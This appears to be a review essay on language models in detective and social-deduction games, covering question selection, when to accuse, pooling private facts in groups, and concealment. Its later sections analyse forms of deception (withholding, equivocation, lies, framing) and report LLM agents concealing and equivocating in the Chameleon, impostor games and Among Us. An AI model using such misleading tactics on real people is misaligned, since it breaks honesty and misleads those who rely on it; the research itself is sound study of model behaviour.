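*BALAR* (Echarghaoui, Wu and Fox, 2026) calculates which question to ask and which suspect to ask. Before the interrogation, a language model lists the main uncertainties in a case, the possible values of each, and a set of candidate questions. For every combination of question, suspect and uncertainty, it labels each possible answer as likely, neutral or unlikely. A program converts the labels into probabilities, picks the question-suspect pair with the highest expected gain, and updates the probabilities after each reply. If the remaining questions look too weak to settle the case in time, the model adds a new uncertainty and more questions.

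The labels depend on the suspect, so this method can in principle represent a murderer who lies, unlike a single error rate, which is the same for every speaker. The method is only as good as the model's predictions of what a guilty person would say.

The paper's abstract reports 14.6% higher accuracy on the AR-Bench detective cases, relative to the best competing method, with the model Qwen2.5-32B. In a version limited to ten questions, accuracy was 46%, and 51% with the reasoning model QwQ-32B. At that level, a relative gain of 14.6% is six or seven percentage points, and the standard error on 100 cases is five. Accuracy rose steadily with more questions on the benchmark's other puzzles and in medical diagnosis, but not on the detective cases. The medical cases provide clearer evidence that calculating expected gain helps. Echarghaoui and colleagues found that the system was right 68% of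 the time when it picked questions by expected gain, 61% when the language model picked them from the same list, and 52% when they were picked at random.

Zhu and colleagues had earlier built an agent called PLAYER* to choose among suspects in murder mystery party games. It tracks what it believes about each character, uses information gain to direct its questions, and drops unlikely suspects as the game goes on. Dropping suspects leaves more questions for the likelier ones, but it is risky when the culprit can lie. A convincing false alibi early on could lead the agent to drop the murderer and question only innocent people from then on.

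### Which kinds of question tell the most

In a line-up, the useful questions are about attributes because the rules allow little else. In *GuessingGame*, Hutson, Vennemeyer and colleagues (2025) tested whether attribute questions are still the useful ones when a model may ask anything. Llama-3.3-70B had up to 50 questions to identify a physical object, with no list of candidates, and played 858 games in each setup.

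The researchers had no fixed set of candidates to count, so they had another model score how strongly each answer supported concepts such as "metal" or "kitchen appliance", and measured how much the resulting beliefs shifted. Questions about attributes such as size, material or shape were the most informative, at 0.19 standard deviations above average, and location questions were the least. A second measure, based on a database of common knowledge, also ranked attribute questions first but put location questions slightly above average, so only the result for attributes looks reliable.

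Games in which the average shift in belief was one standard deviation larger were 43% shorter. But a convincing lie would shift a detective's beliefs as much as an important truth, so this measure would need to change before use in an adversarial whodunit.

The format of the questions mattered much more than their subject. Llama found the object in 32% of games when it could ask only yes/no questions. When it could ask anything, it found the object in 39%, but 94% of its questions were still yes/no. When Hutson and colleagues required open questions, such as what the object was made of, its success rate rose to 97%. An open answer can provide far more than the one bit available from a yes/no answer, as Intel's lists do in WhoDunitEnv.

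### Training a model to ask

When a model is trained only on wins and losses, it is hard to determine which of its questions helped. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, published in February 2026, describes a way to reward each question separately. After every answer in a game of Twenty Questions, the training program checks the probability the model assigns to the correct word. The reward for that turn depends on the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one, so doubling the probability counts as one bit.

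This reward is closely related to expected information gain, but it measures the information the model actually gained about the correct word instead of averaging over all the words that might be correct. The program therefore needs access to the solution during training, which it has in a whodunit where it assigns the culprit.

The method helped small models considerably. On 433 new words, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model won 13% of games before this training, 24% after training on the final result alone, and 34% after training that also rewarded changes in belief. DeepSeek-V3.2, with about 670 billion parameters, won 14%. The models in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* also learned sooner to stop repeating questions when they received the extra reward.

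The reward counts increases in the probability of the right answer but not decreases, which could matter in a game with liars. If a lie made a detective doubt the real culprit, and a later answer restored its confidence, the detective would earn a reward for the recovery without having made any progress overall. Counting decreases too would fix this.

### When to accuse

A player also has to decide when to stop asking. Suppose each question lowers the score, a right accusation adds 1 point, a wrong one subtracts c points, and an unsolved case adds 0. If the player thinks its leading suspect is guilty with probability q, accusing now adds q − (1 − q)c points on average. This is better than leaving the case unsolved when q is greater than c/(1 + c). If a wrong accusation subtracts nine times as many points as a right one adds, the player should be at least 90% sure before accusing.

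One more question is worth asking when

(q′ − q)(1 + c) > k

where q′ is the average probability of the leading suspect after the answer. With two equally likely suspects, a reliable answer would raise q from 50% to 100%, which easily justifies a cheap question. With one suspect left, q′ equals q, and asking again only costs time.

Different games call for different stopping rules. In WhoDunitEnv, the player can ask questions without penalty until the turns run out, and the success rate doesn't penalize false accusations. In Grand and colleagues' version of Guess Who?, the player should always use all eight questions. In Clue, waiting is risky because a rival may accuse first. If r is the probability that this happens before the player's next turn, the player should wait only if (1 − r)q′ is greater than q.

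Grand and colleagues used a similar rule in Battleship. Their program asked a question only if the expected chance of a hit after the answer, multiplied by 0.95, was higher than the current chance. The rule raised the targeting score from 0.74 to 0.76 for Llama-4-Scout and from 0.75 to 0.78 for GPT-4o, much smaller gains than those from choosing better shots. It also spread the questions over the game. Without it, Llama-4-Scout asked nearly all of its questions at the start, before it was clear which ones would be needed.

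A player that looks only one question ahead can stop too soon, because a question may help only when combined with a later one. Suppose there are two suspects, one answer in ten is wrong, and the first answer has made the player 90% sure. If a second answer agrees, the player accuses the same suspect, and if it disagrees, the player is back to 50–50. The average chance of being right stays at exactly 90%, although the second answer provides an average of 0.21 bits of information. Two more questions, however, would let the player go with the majority of three answers and be right 97% of the time.

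BALAR uses a simpler rule for the detective cases and stops once one suspect's probability passes a fixed threshold. That works if the probabilities are accurate. A system that is right only 60% of the time when it reports 90% will accuse too early, and a murderer who can make it overconfident only has to mislead it until a suspect's probability passes the threshold.

Most of these tests don't measure how well a model decides when to stop asking questions. AR-Bench's own evaluation has the model use all 25 rounds, and Cui and colleagues end the game only when one item is left, which amounts to an infinite penalty for a wrong guess. A whodunit that lets the player accuse at any time can test this decision, but only if the player is told the penalty for a wrong accusation and for an extra question.

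### Newer models

The most capable model in these experiments on questioning is GPT-5, released in August 2025. In Battleship, it asked more informative questions than people did and wasted almost none. GPT-4o's vague interrogations and Llama-4-Scout's useless questions are therefore poor evidence of how well the leading models of late 2026 ask questions.

In the closest results for 2026 models, from Fan and colleagues, GPT-5.4 lost about half of the questioning games and Gemini-3.1-pro lost about a quarter. The designers had filtered out the easiest games, so these results show that some questioning games were still hard for those models, but not that the models were bad at asking questions. They also don't show how much of the failure came from the questions and how much from deduction. Giving a current model the computed questions in some games and the computed guess in others, as in Guess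 Who?, would show this.

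## Sharing private facts within a group

A group can hold enough evidence to name the culprit and still accuse the wrong suspect, even if every member is honest and reasons sensibly. This happens when different members know different decisive facts and nobody mentions them.

### A small example

Somebody has poisoned a guest at dinner, and the suspects are Quinn and Reed. Three agents investigate, and every clue counts equally.

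| Clue | Points to | Who knows it |
|---|---|---|
| Quinn quarreled with the victim that morning | Quinn | all three agents |
| Quinn was alone in the kitchen before dinner | Quinn | all three agents |
| Reed bought poison last week | Reed | agent 1 |
| Reed gave a false alibi | Reed | agent 2 |
| Reed inherits the victim's house | Reed | agent 3 |

Each of the three agents knows the same two clues against Quinn and a different clue against Reed, so each suspects Quinn. Together they have three clues against Reed and only two against Quinn. If they start by comparing opinions, they will find that they all agree, and they may accuse Quinn without discussing the evidence. If only one agent mentions its clue against Reed, the other two will then know two clues against each suspect. All three agents have to share these clues before every agent can see that Reed is the likelier culprit.

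Psychologists call a group task a hidden profile when the facts that everybody knows favor a wrong answer and the facts that only individual members know reveal the right one. Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the task in 1985 to study how groups pool information. In the symmetric version of WhoDunitEnv, agents also hold different facts, but those facts only rule suspects out, so a careful agent can tell when it doesn't know enough. In a hidden profile, an agent's own evidence already favors somebody, so it has less reason to ask what the others know.

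### Why private facts stay private

Lightle, Kagel and Arkes, in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, list several reasons why people fail at these tasks. Groups spend too much of their time on facts that everybody already has, members can't remember everything they read, and they remember best what supports their first choice. (People who are competing may also hold facts back on purpose, a motive that Toma and Butera, in *Hidden Profiles and Concealed Information*, compare with cooperation.)

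Simple probability explains part of the problem. If each member mentions any given fact it knows with probability p, independently of the others, then a fact known to n members comes up with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each of three members independently mentions a clue they know with probability p = 0.3, a clue all three know comes up 66% of the time and a private one 30%. All three private clues in the poisoning case come up only 3% of the time (0.3³). With p = 0.8, all three come up 51% of the time. In a group of seven who each hold one decisive clue, all seven clues come up 21% of the time at that same p.

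A group's beliefs about its task also matter. Stasser and Stewart (1992), in *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, had university students read a murder mystery and then discuss it in groups. Some groups believed they had enough evidence to determine who was guilty, and others believed they did not. When the critical clues were private, 67% of the groups that believed they had enough evidence identified the guilty suspect, compared with 35% of the others. They also talked more about the critical clues. A designer could easily test whether telling language models that they have enough evidence helps them too.

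### HiddenBench

The main test of this ability in language models is HiddenBench, which first appeared in 2025. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2026) present the revised version, which has 65 tasks. They wrote three by hand and adapted five from studies of people, including Stasser and Stewart's. GPT-4.1 wrote 200 more, and they kept the 57 on which GPT-4.1 agents chose correctly at least 80% of the time with all the facts and at most 20% of the time with only one agent's share of them.

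In one handmade task, four village leaders must choose where to evacuate. They all know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill, which makes it look like a poor choice. One leader knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Together, these two facts rule out the bridge. A third leader knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth knows that a massive fire has blocked the truck, which together rule out the tunnel. North Hill is the right answer because it also has a driveway.

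Most groups have four agents and a few have three, and each agent has one private fact on average. Nobody tells the agents that their information differs, and they are instructed to write messages of only one or two sentences. A message that short can fit one private fact, but an agent can't tell which of its facts is private.

Across 15 models, an average of 30.1% of agents chose correctly after discussion, compared with 80.7% when each agent had every fact from the start. Random guessing would score about 33%, since most tasks have three options and a few have four. The agents did slightly worse because the shared facts had led them toward a wrong option.

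Gemini-2.5-Pro did best, scoring 67% after discussion and 98% when given all the facts. Gemini-2.5-Flash came next among the Gemini models, at 55%. The GPT-5 models did little better than much smaller ones, and discussion did not help GPT-5-Nano at all. Models that reasoned well from complete evidence therefore did not reliably share facts well. A comparison with 24 groups of people on the three handmade tasks shows the same thing.

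| | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

GPT-4.1 was better than people at using the full evidence but worse at bringing it together.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, but the gap also appears in a newer one. In *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026) ran HiddenBench on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with its reasoning mode switched off. The model was right 90% of the time when it had all the facts, but only 25% of its groups voted correctly after two rounds of discussion. A separate copy that read the whole discussion was right 26% of the time, less often than one that saw only the question and the options (36%). The agents had stated only 1.7% of the private facts in full, though this count misses paraphrases.

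### How discussions go wrong

Li and colleagues found that weaker models tended to agree on an answer before anyone had shared a private fact. Stronger models said when a fact was new to them and asked what else the others knew.

Longer discussions did not solve the problem. On the three handmade tasks, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 11% after five rounds to 23% after 15, then fell to 13% after 20. Larger groups did worse overall, with 51% accuracy for three agents and 2% for seven, but groups of different sizes played different tasks, and the larger sizes had only five tasks each. Telling one of four agents to argue against the others raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23% to 49%, but lowered Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 89% to 31%.

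Agents may also share their facts selectively. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on a counting task much like the poisoning case. In each of three rounds, five agents stated a recommendation and could reveal one private clue. The models that reason before answering mostly revealed clues that supported their current choice. An agent that suspects Quinn and shares clues this way would mention only those against Quinn. Without telling any lies, it would keep the others from learning what it knew about Reed.

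GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, more often revealed enough evidence to settle the case than the reasoning models did, but it used that evidence less well. It still gained more from discussion than they did.

Conformity is another obstacle. Mansuri and colleagues model a group in which a few agents have the right answer and most have a wrong one. Let c be the chance that an agent who privately disagrees with the majority publicly goes along with it, and a the chance that such an agent then adopts the majority's answer. Let γ measure how strongly open disagreement moves agents toward the right answer, after subtracting moves away from it. The correct minority grows only if

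c < γ / (γ + a)

With a = 0.5 and γ = 0.6, for example, agents must go along with the majority less than 55% of the time. In the experiments, discussion helped less the further a group was above its threshold. Turning reasoning off helped, mainly because agents then adopted the majority's answer less often. The formula describes how opinions spread, not how clues do, so it can't explain how the three agents in the poisoning case could recover when they all start out wrong. Mansuri and colleagues found that when hidden clues came out, real groups recovered more often than their model predicted.

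Repetition can mislead a group even after all the facts are known. Imel and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash a complete list of facts, each labeled with the agents who had stated it. When the shared facts pointed to the wrong answer, the model was right 73% of the time with the labels and 97% without them. It evidently gave a fact more weight when four agents had stated it, although all four had received it from the program.

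Using several copies of one model may offer little protection against such mistakes. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, found that in the cooperative card game Hanabi, copies of a model often misread the same teammate in the same way. Three copies of Claude Opus 5.5 were equivalent to only about 1.1 independent observers. The study did not test hidden profiles, but copies could likewise all overlook the same missing fact.

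### Getting the facts out

Li and colleagues tried several remedies on 18 of their tasks.

| Procedure | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 4% | 17% |
| Another agent summarizes each round | 24% | 71% |
| Each agent shares one or two facts and a doubt about the leading answer, for two rounds | 80% | 73% |
| Each agent reveals everything it knows at the start | 93% | 98% |

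Once the facts had been shared, both models almost always reached the right answer, so their main problem was sharing them. The size of the gains is less certain. Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 17% in ordinary discussion in this experiment but 55% on the full benchmark. Chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference, since 15 of the 18 tasks were a random sample. The two experiments may have used different settings.

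Agents can easily reveal everything they know when each has five facts, but not when each has a long script or a large set of documents. *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, August 2026) describes a method that instead directs the discussion one message at a time. After each message, every agent reports how likely it thinks each answer is. A program then estimates how uncertain and divided the group is, whether the last message added anything new, and whether the group has become confident without good evidence.

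A controller uses these estimates to choose what to request next. It can ask the agent whose view differs most from the group's to challenge the leading answer or explain a disagreement. It can also ask the agent that has spoken least to give a new fact or share evidence. Some versions can also end the discussion and call a vote.

These are the average results for 12 models on HiddenBench.

| Condition | Right group answers |
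|---|---|
| No discussion | 9% |
| Agents speak in a fixed order | 27% |
| Every agent has all the facts, no discussion | 70% |
| Controller that follows fixed rules | 83% |
| Language model as controller | 80% |
| Language model as controller, able to end the discussion | 80% |

The ability to stop made no difference on average here, but it raised accuracy from 62% to 67% on a second benchmark, about planning group trips.

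Babu and colleagues attribute the improvement to adapting each request to the state of the discussion, but much of it may come from asking agents for facts that nobody has mentioned. The agents who spoke in a fixed order received no such requests. Removing the request that invites quiet agents to speak lowered accuracy more than removing any other request. Li and colleagues also got large gains from a procedure that never adapts. A fairer comparison would keep the fixed order but ask every speaker for a new fact.

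The method also has a statistical guarantee. Before sending a request, the program tries the alternatives on copies of the discussion and replaces the controller's choice if another would have scored much better. The guarantee limits how far a choice can fall short on the program's own score for the discussion, but it does not ensure that the group's answer is likely to be right. On the same 12 models, this check changed each controller's average accuracy by about one percentage point or less.

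### Playing the same case twice

A designer can separate failures to share facts from failures to reason by giving the same case to a single agent with all the facts and to a group that has to pool them. If the single agent fails, the case is too hard for the model or has too much text. If only the group fails, the problem lies in the discussion. On HiddenBench, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's groups fell 75 points short of a perfect score, while a single agent with all the facts fell only 10 points short, so most of the groups' failures came from the discussion. *Group Composition and Decision Making* describes a similar comparison with people, in which groups of three discussed Stasser and Stewart's mystery with either identical or partly private evidence.

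A group can score higher than a single agent that has all the facts, since discussion also gives the models more chances to think. On the trip-planning benchmark, agents with all the facts and no discussion scored 37%, while groups that had to pool their facts scored 50% even when they spoke in a fixed order. A third run, in which every group member has all the facts before the discussion, would show how much discussion helps apart from sharing facts.

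Recording which facts the agents state also helps to separate failures of sharing from failures of deduction. In a line-up, the program can check after each message whether the facts stated so far leave only one suspect. Mansuri and colleagues point out that groups are almost never right without enough shared evidence, so their accuracy is roughly the rate at which they share enough multiplied by the rate at which they then answer correctly. A group that shares enough in 40% of games and answers correctly in 90% of those will win about 36% of all games. A group that shares enough in 90% and answers correctly in 40% of those will win just as often, but it needs help with deduction, whereas the first group needs help with sharing.

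A group can also reach the right answer without sharing information well. In *Right Answers, Wrong States*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) divided reliable information among agents, then checked both their answer and their combined account of the facts. Dividing the information made the accounts about 34% worse than when it was all in one place, but lowered the accuracy of the answers by only 7% to 12%. Many questions depended on only some of the facts, so a group could answer them correctly while missing the rest.

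Finally, the private facts should not always be the useful ones. They always are in HiddenBench, and Imel and colleagues found that a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, was right 91% of the time when it saw only the private facts and 6% when it saw only the shared ones. A model could do well by learning to distrust whatever everybody knows. To prevent this, they built CrossProfile, a benchmark that keeps the facts of each case the same but changes who holds them. A rule that kept the least widely known facts led to the right answer at least 90% of the time when the useful facts were private and the misleading ones shared, but at most 40% of the time when the reverse was true. In the poisoning case, the designer could tell everybody the three clues against Reed and give each clue against Quinn to a single agent. Reed would still be the more likely culprit, but a group that had learned to distrust shared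 evidence would accuse Quinn.

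## Concealing: silence, evasion and lies

In HiddenBench, agents keep facts private because they don't realize that the others need them, whereas a culprit playing the game has a reason to hide facts.

### Four ways to mislead

Suppose a guest called Finch stole a ring from the study during a party, and another guest asks whether Finch went into the study that evening. Finch could mislead the questioner in four ways.

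| Form | What Finch might say | Why it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding | "I was in the garden at nine." | It is true, but it leaves out the visit to the study at half past nine |
| Equivocation | "People were in and out of there all evening, so it's hard to say who was there when." | It sounds like an answer but doesn't say whether Finch went in |
| False statement | "I never went into the study." | Finch did go in |
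| Casting suspicion | "Cope left in a great hurry. Has anybody asked why?" | It turns attention to an innocent guest |

Casting suspicion overlaps with the other forms, because the remark about Cope could be true, vague or false.

False statements are the easiest to find because a program that records the whole game can check each claim against the record, although this doesn't show whether a false claim was a lie or a mistake. To detect withholding, researchers need to know what the player knew and whether an innocent player would have mentioned it. Identifying equivocation takes judgment, so they have to ask people or another language model to label it.

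Even in Clue, where nobody can lie about their cards, a player with two matching cards can withhold information by showing the one the suggester has already seen.

### A culprit among the witnesses

The following game is invented for illustration. Ash, Bell, Cope, Dale and Finch are both the suspects and the players, and each knows what they themselves wore to the party. A public clue reveals that the thief wore a green scarf. Only Finch wore one. The innocent players must tell the truth, but the culprit may lie.

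If nobody noticed anyone else's clothes, questioning the players doesn't help identify the thief. All five deny wearing a green scarf, so each is still 20% likely to be the thief. More questions don't help either, as long as Finch tells a consistent story about a blue scarf.

Now suppose that each player has a 30% chance of having noticed any given attribute of any other player. Finch's lie goes uncontradicted only if all four of the others missed the scarf, which has probability 0.7⁴, or about 24%. Somebody therefore contradicts the lie about 76% of the time. If a second clue mentions boots that only Finch wore, Finch has to lie twice, and both lies escape only about 6% of the time (0.24²). In general, if n other players each have a chance s of having noticed any given attribute, k independent lies all escape with probability

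(1 − s)^(nk)

A contradiction narrows the suspects to two players. If Dale says that Finch's scarf was green and Finch denies it, one of them must be the culprit, because only the culprit may lie. Either Finch is lying to escape or Dale is lying to frame Finch. A second witness against Finch proves Finch guilty, because the two accusers can't both be the culprit. Finch is also guilty if another player says that Dale's scarf was a different color. No honest player would say that about the real thief, so anyone whom another player vouches for must be innocent.

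The table shows how much these inferences help when there is one clue. It assumes that the innocent players report everything they noticed, that Finch says nothing about the others, and that the group chooses at random among the suspects it can't rule out.

| Chance of having noticed an attribute | One lie escapes | Two lies both escape | Group names the culprit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 20% |
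| 10% | 66% | 43% | 42% |
| 30% | 24% | 6% | 81% |
| 50% | 6% | 0.4% | 97% |

The designer of such a game should therefore make the players' knowledge overlap, so that they can deduce who is guilty and lying is risky. If nothing overlaps, the group can only guess, but if a great deal does, the culprit is nearly always caught and the game can't be used to tell good liars from bad ones.

The overlap also affects the other forms of concealment. Finch shouldn't vouch for anybody, because that would clear a suspect. But saying nothing is suspicious, since an innocent player would have nothing to report about any of the other four only 24% of the time. A group that accounts for this can do better than the table shows. Framing somebody is worse still. If Finch claims that Cope wore the green scarf, only Finch and Cope remain as candidates, which raises Finch's risk from one in five to at least one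 in two.

Two of the assumptions matter a lot. The first is that witnesses notice each attribute independently, but somebody who noticed Finch's scarf probably noticed the boots as well. If everybody who saw one saw both, the two lies would both go undetected 24% of the time, as often as a single lie. A designer who wants a second lie to add risk should give the two facts to different witnesses. The second assumption is that there is only one liar. In Werewolf, two werewolves can vouch for each other or jointly accuse a villager, so neither vouching nor accusation proves anything by itself.

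### The Chameleon

In the ring game, only the culprit has anything to hide, but in the Chameleon, a party game from 2017, the innocent players also have a secret. In *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?*, Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu (2026) analyzed the game mathematically and had language models play it.

One player is secretly the chameleon. Everyone sees a category and a list of possible secret words, and everyone but the chameleon learns which word is the secret one. The players speak in random order, each giving a one-word hint after hearing the earlier ones. They then vote on who the chameleon is, with ties broken at random. If they choose the wrong player, the chameleon wins. If they choose the right one, the chameleon gets one guess at the secret word and still wins if it is correct. The other players must therefore find the chameleon while keeping the word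 from it. Karabag and colleagues left out the discussion that comes before the vote in the board game.

In one of their games, the category was historical periods, with 16 possibilities such as the Bronze Age and the Cold War. The secret was the Industrial Revolution, and the four hints were "Factory", "Steam", "Textiles" and "Coal". One of the four players, the chameleon, didn't know the word, but all the hints fit it. A chameleon who spoke after "Factory" could easily have worked out the secret.

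### Why both extremes lose

To analyze the game, Karabag and colleagues assume that the informed players agree on a strategy in advance and that the chameleon knows that strategy. Let N be the number of players and K the number of possible words. For each secret word w, let D^w be the probabilities with which an informed player gives each possible hint.

A concealing strategy uses nearly the same hints whatever the secret is. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical. A strategy is concealing at level α if KL(D^wᵢ ‖ D^wⱼ) ≤ α for every pair of words. Against the best chameleon, the informed players then win with probability at most

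1/N + ((N − 1)/N²) √((K − 1)α/K)

When α is zero, this limit is 1/N, because the chameleon can give the same kind of hints as everyone else and the vote is no better than chance. The simplest such strategy is for everyone to say the same thing whatever the secret is, and then vote for the first speaker. With four players and 16 words, this catches the chameleon a quarter of the time. A caught chameleon then has to guess the word blindly and is wrong 15 times out of 16, so the informed players win 1/4 × 15/16, or 23%, of games.

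A revealing strategy uses very different hints for different words. The L1 distance adds up the differences between two sets of probabilities and runs from 0, when they are identical, to 2, when they have no hint in common. A strategy is revealing at level α if this distance is at least α for every pair of words. When α is at least 1, the informed players win with probability at most

6(K − 1) ((2 − α)/α)^((N − 1)α/(2α − 2))

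This limit shrinks exponentially as players join, because each new hint helps the chameleon tell the secret word from the others. With 16 words and α = 1.5, the limit is 64% for four players, which rules out very little, but less than 0.1% for eight. When α is 2, no two words share a hint, so a single hint reveals the secret word.

The informed players do better if each hint rules out only some of the words. Suppose there are four players and 15 words. The first hint fits 12 of the words, including the secret one, the next fits nine of those, then six, then three. The chameleon also has to rule out three words on its turn, without knowing which word to keep. If it rules out the secret, the others know at once who it is. They stop giving information, and the chameleon has to guess among the three words it removed. Karabag and colleagues prove that this strategy wins with probability at least

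((ln(N + 1) + 0.4)/N) × (l − 1)/l

where l is K/(N + 1), the number of words that each hint removes. In this example that is 33%, compared with 23% for saying the same thing every time. The strategy depends on a code agreed in advance, since few ordinary words fit exactly 12 of 15 historical periods. Without a code, players could still start with a broad hint and let later ones narrow the list.

### How models played it

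For each pairing of models, Karabag and colleagues ran 100 four-player games with 16 possible words. In the games below, GPT-5 was the chameleon, and the informed players were three copies of the model named in the first column.

| Informed players | Found the chameleon | Chameleon then named the word | Informed players won |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 45% | 93% | 3% |
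| GPT-4o | 43% | 98% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35% | 83% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29% | 82% | 5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 23% | 91% | 2% |

All the models did much worse than the 23% they could have achieved by ignoring the secret. GPT-5 was the best at finding the chameleon but never won, because the chameleon always guessed the word. The hints gave away too much. When GPT-4.1 played every role, the chameleon could name the word about 85% of the time from the first informed player's hint alone, and about 95% of the time from all three hints.

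Telling the models to be more secretive helped little. In games where Llama played every role, Karabag and colleagues asked the informed players to be as cryptic as possible. The chameleon's correct guesses fell from 86% to 68%, but the informed players also found the chameleon only half as often, so their win rate rose only from 6% to 7%. The researchers then added a pattern to the model's internal activity that they had found to be associated with cryptic hints. For the secret word "Machu Picchu", the hints changed from "Inca", "Andes" and "Peru" to "Mountain", "Fog" and "Terrain". The win rate rose to 11%, still about half of what the players would achieve by saying the same thing every time.

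Without special instructions, Llama's internal activity was close to its pattern for medium secrecy. Karabag and colleagues suggest that the models try to strike a balance but underestimate how much others can infer from a hint. That seems plausible, since a hint that fits the secret and two or three other words may seem vague to the speaker but still rule out most of a list of 16 words.

I treat these results as evidence about the models' habits rather than the limits of their ability. Every game was a new conversation, so no player could learn from an earlier loss, and GPT-5 used a low reasoning setting. The scoring also differed from the board game, which gives the chameleon fewer points for winning by a guess. Here a correct guess counted as a full win, so hints that revealed too much hurt the other players more.

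### Newer models and a single hint

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, tested newer models on the inference part of the Chameleon. They asked GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to name the secret word and the chameleon, but did not report new win rates. These models did about as well as the best open-weight model in the study, or slightly better. In the open-weight models, the researchers could identify the chameleon from a model's internal activity more accurately than the model did when asked, so a player's stated suspicions may understate what it has detected.

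The best evidence about newer models' hints comes from *SNEAK* (Avsian and Heck, 2026), a test that reduces the Chameleon to a single hint. The model sees a category, a list of usually 12 words and the secret word, and writes a hint of up to five words. A second language model, the ally, knows the secret and must pick the hint out from five decoys. A third, the chameleon, must guess the secret from the hint. For the secret word "hat", a good hint is "rabbit", because somebody who knows the word will think of a magician.

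Usefulness measures how well the ally does, and leakage measures how well the chameleon does. Both use a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. A hint's overall score is its usefulness multiplied by the share that doesn't leak. The table gives averages over all the hints.

| Source of the hint | Usefulness | Leakage | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, best of three hints | 91 | 34 | 59 |
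| Gemma-3-27B | 92 | 59 | 35 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88 | 69 | 22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63 | 50 | 21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15 | 12 | 10 |
| A synonym for the category | 31 | 8 | 28 |
| A synonym for the secret word | 76 | 71 | 12 |

As in the full game, a hint with almost no information beat several strong models. Here, a synonym for the category scored higher than Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Gemini 3.1 Pro's hints gave both listeners little more information than a random word would. This may be due to a formatting problem rather than caution.

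The comparison with people is unfair, though. Avsian and Heck collected three human hints for each word and counted only the best. They also told the models that a hint "should strongly hint at the secret word" and should not apply equally well to many of the candidates. A model that follows those instructions will leak. They asked people to show that they knew the word without revealing it too directly, which is closer to the real aim. So the test doesn't show that the newer models can't write a discreet hint. Repeating it with the human instructions and one human hint per word would help check whether they can.

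Gemma-3-27B leaked much less when it wrote a hint for the word and then a second hint based on the first. Leakage fell from 59 to 26 and usefulness from 92 to 63, which raised the overall score from 35 to 41. For GPT-5.4, the same procedure raised both usefulness and leakage, and the overall score hardly changed.

### Blending in

In a related family of games, the odd one out gets a different word from the other players. Fu's *Who's the Impostor?* had nine models play 90,720 four-player games in which three players shared a word and the impostor had a related one. Everyone described their word, and then the group voted on who the impostor was. The impostor won 27.8% to 69.0% of games, depending on the model. A random vote would miss the impostor about 75% of the time, so if escaping the vote is enough to win, every group did better than guessing.

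Models that were better at detecting the impostor also tended to get better results, but with only nine models, this could easily be chance. Speaking in the middle or near the end reduced the impostor's chance of winning by about one percentage point. It is surprising that speaking order mattered so little, since a late speaker has heard more descriptions to imitate.

*SocialGym* (2026) includes a similar game, Undercover, in which a player with the minority word first has to work out from the others' descriptions that it is in the minority. Until then, it has nothing to conceal and describes its own word. In one game, the majority had "telescope" and two GPT-5-mini players had "microscope". GPT-5-mini was the only model that switched to describing the majority's word after hearing the others. Players who blended in went out in the first round 19% of the time, compared with 37% for those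 who kept describing their own word. Some of that difference may be because GPT-5-mini plays better in other ways.

Competent innocent players can also make concealment easier, because good play by one person no longer looks unusual. In Insider, another game in *SocialGym*, one player secretly knows a word that the group has to find. Everybody loses if the group never finds it, so the Insider has to help without standing out. When GPT-5-mini played the ordinary members, they worked toward the word together, so a correct guess didn't reveal who the Insider was. They caught the Insider in only 26% of the games in which they found the word. The much smaller Qwen3-1.7B caught the Insider in 76%, after one member made an accusation and the others copied it word for word.

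### Vague talk in Among Us

Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, studied which forms of concealment agents use when they can talk freely. They ran 1,100 text games of Among Us with four to eight players, all using Llama 3.2, and had Gemini label what the agents said in meetings. Of the messages Gemini labeled as deceptive, 91.2% were equivocation, 2.2% were false statements and 0.7% were withholding (which the paper calls "concealment"). The remaining 6% were incomplete or unclear.

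They conclude that the agents preferred ambiguity to lies, and suggest that safety training may discourage outright falsehoods but not vague answers. This is possible, but the labels provide weak support for it. The published list has no label for an honest message. One of its examples of equivocation is "I was near Storage earlier, but I didn't really see what happened." An innocent crew member could truthfully say the same thing.

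The agents also rarely made factual claims. In a separate analysis of the same games, 98% of messages were suggestions or requests, such as a proposal to check a particular room. Only 1.7% of the impostors' messages and 0.5% of the crew's stated something as fact. The low rate of lying may therefore reflect how rarely Llama 3.2 makes factual claims in meetings rather than any reluctance to lie.

Equivocation was more common in games where the group ejected more players (a correlation of about 0.57). Milkowski and Weninger interpret this as a response to social pressure. But games with more ejections also have more meetings, and therefore more messages of every kind. A better test would compare the share of vague messages before and after someone accuses the speaker. None of the forms of deception reliably predicted who won.

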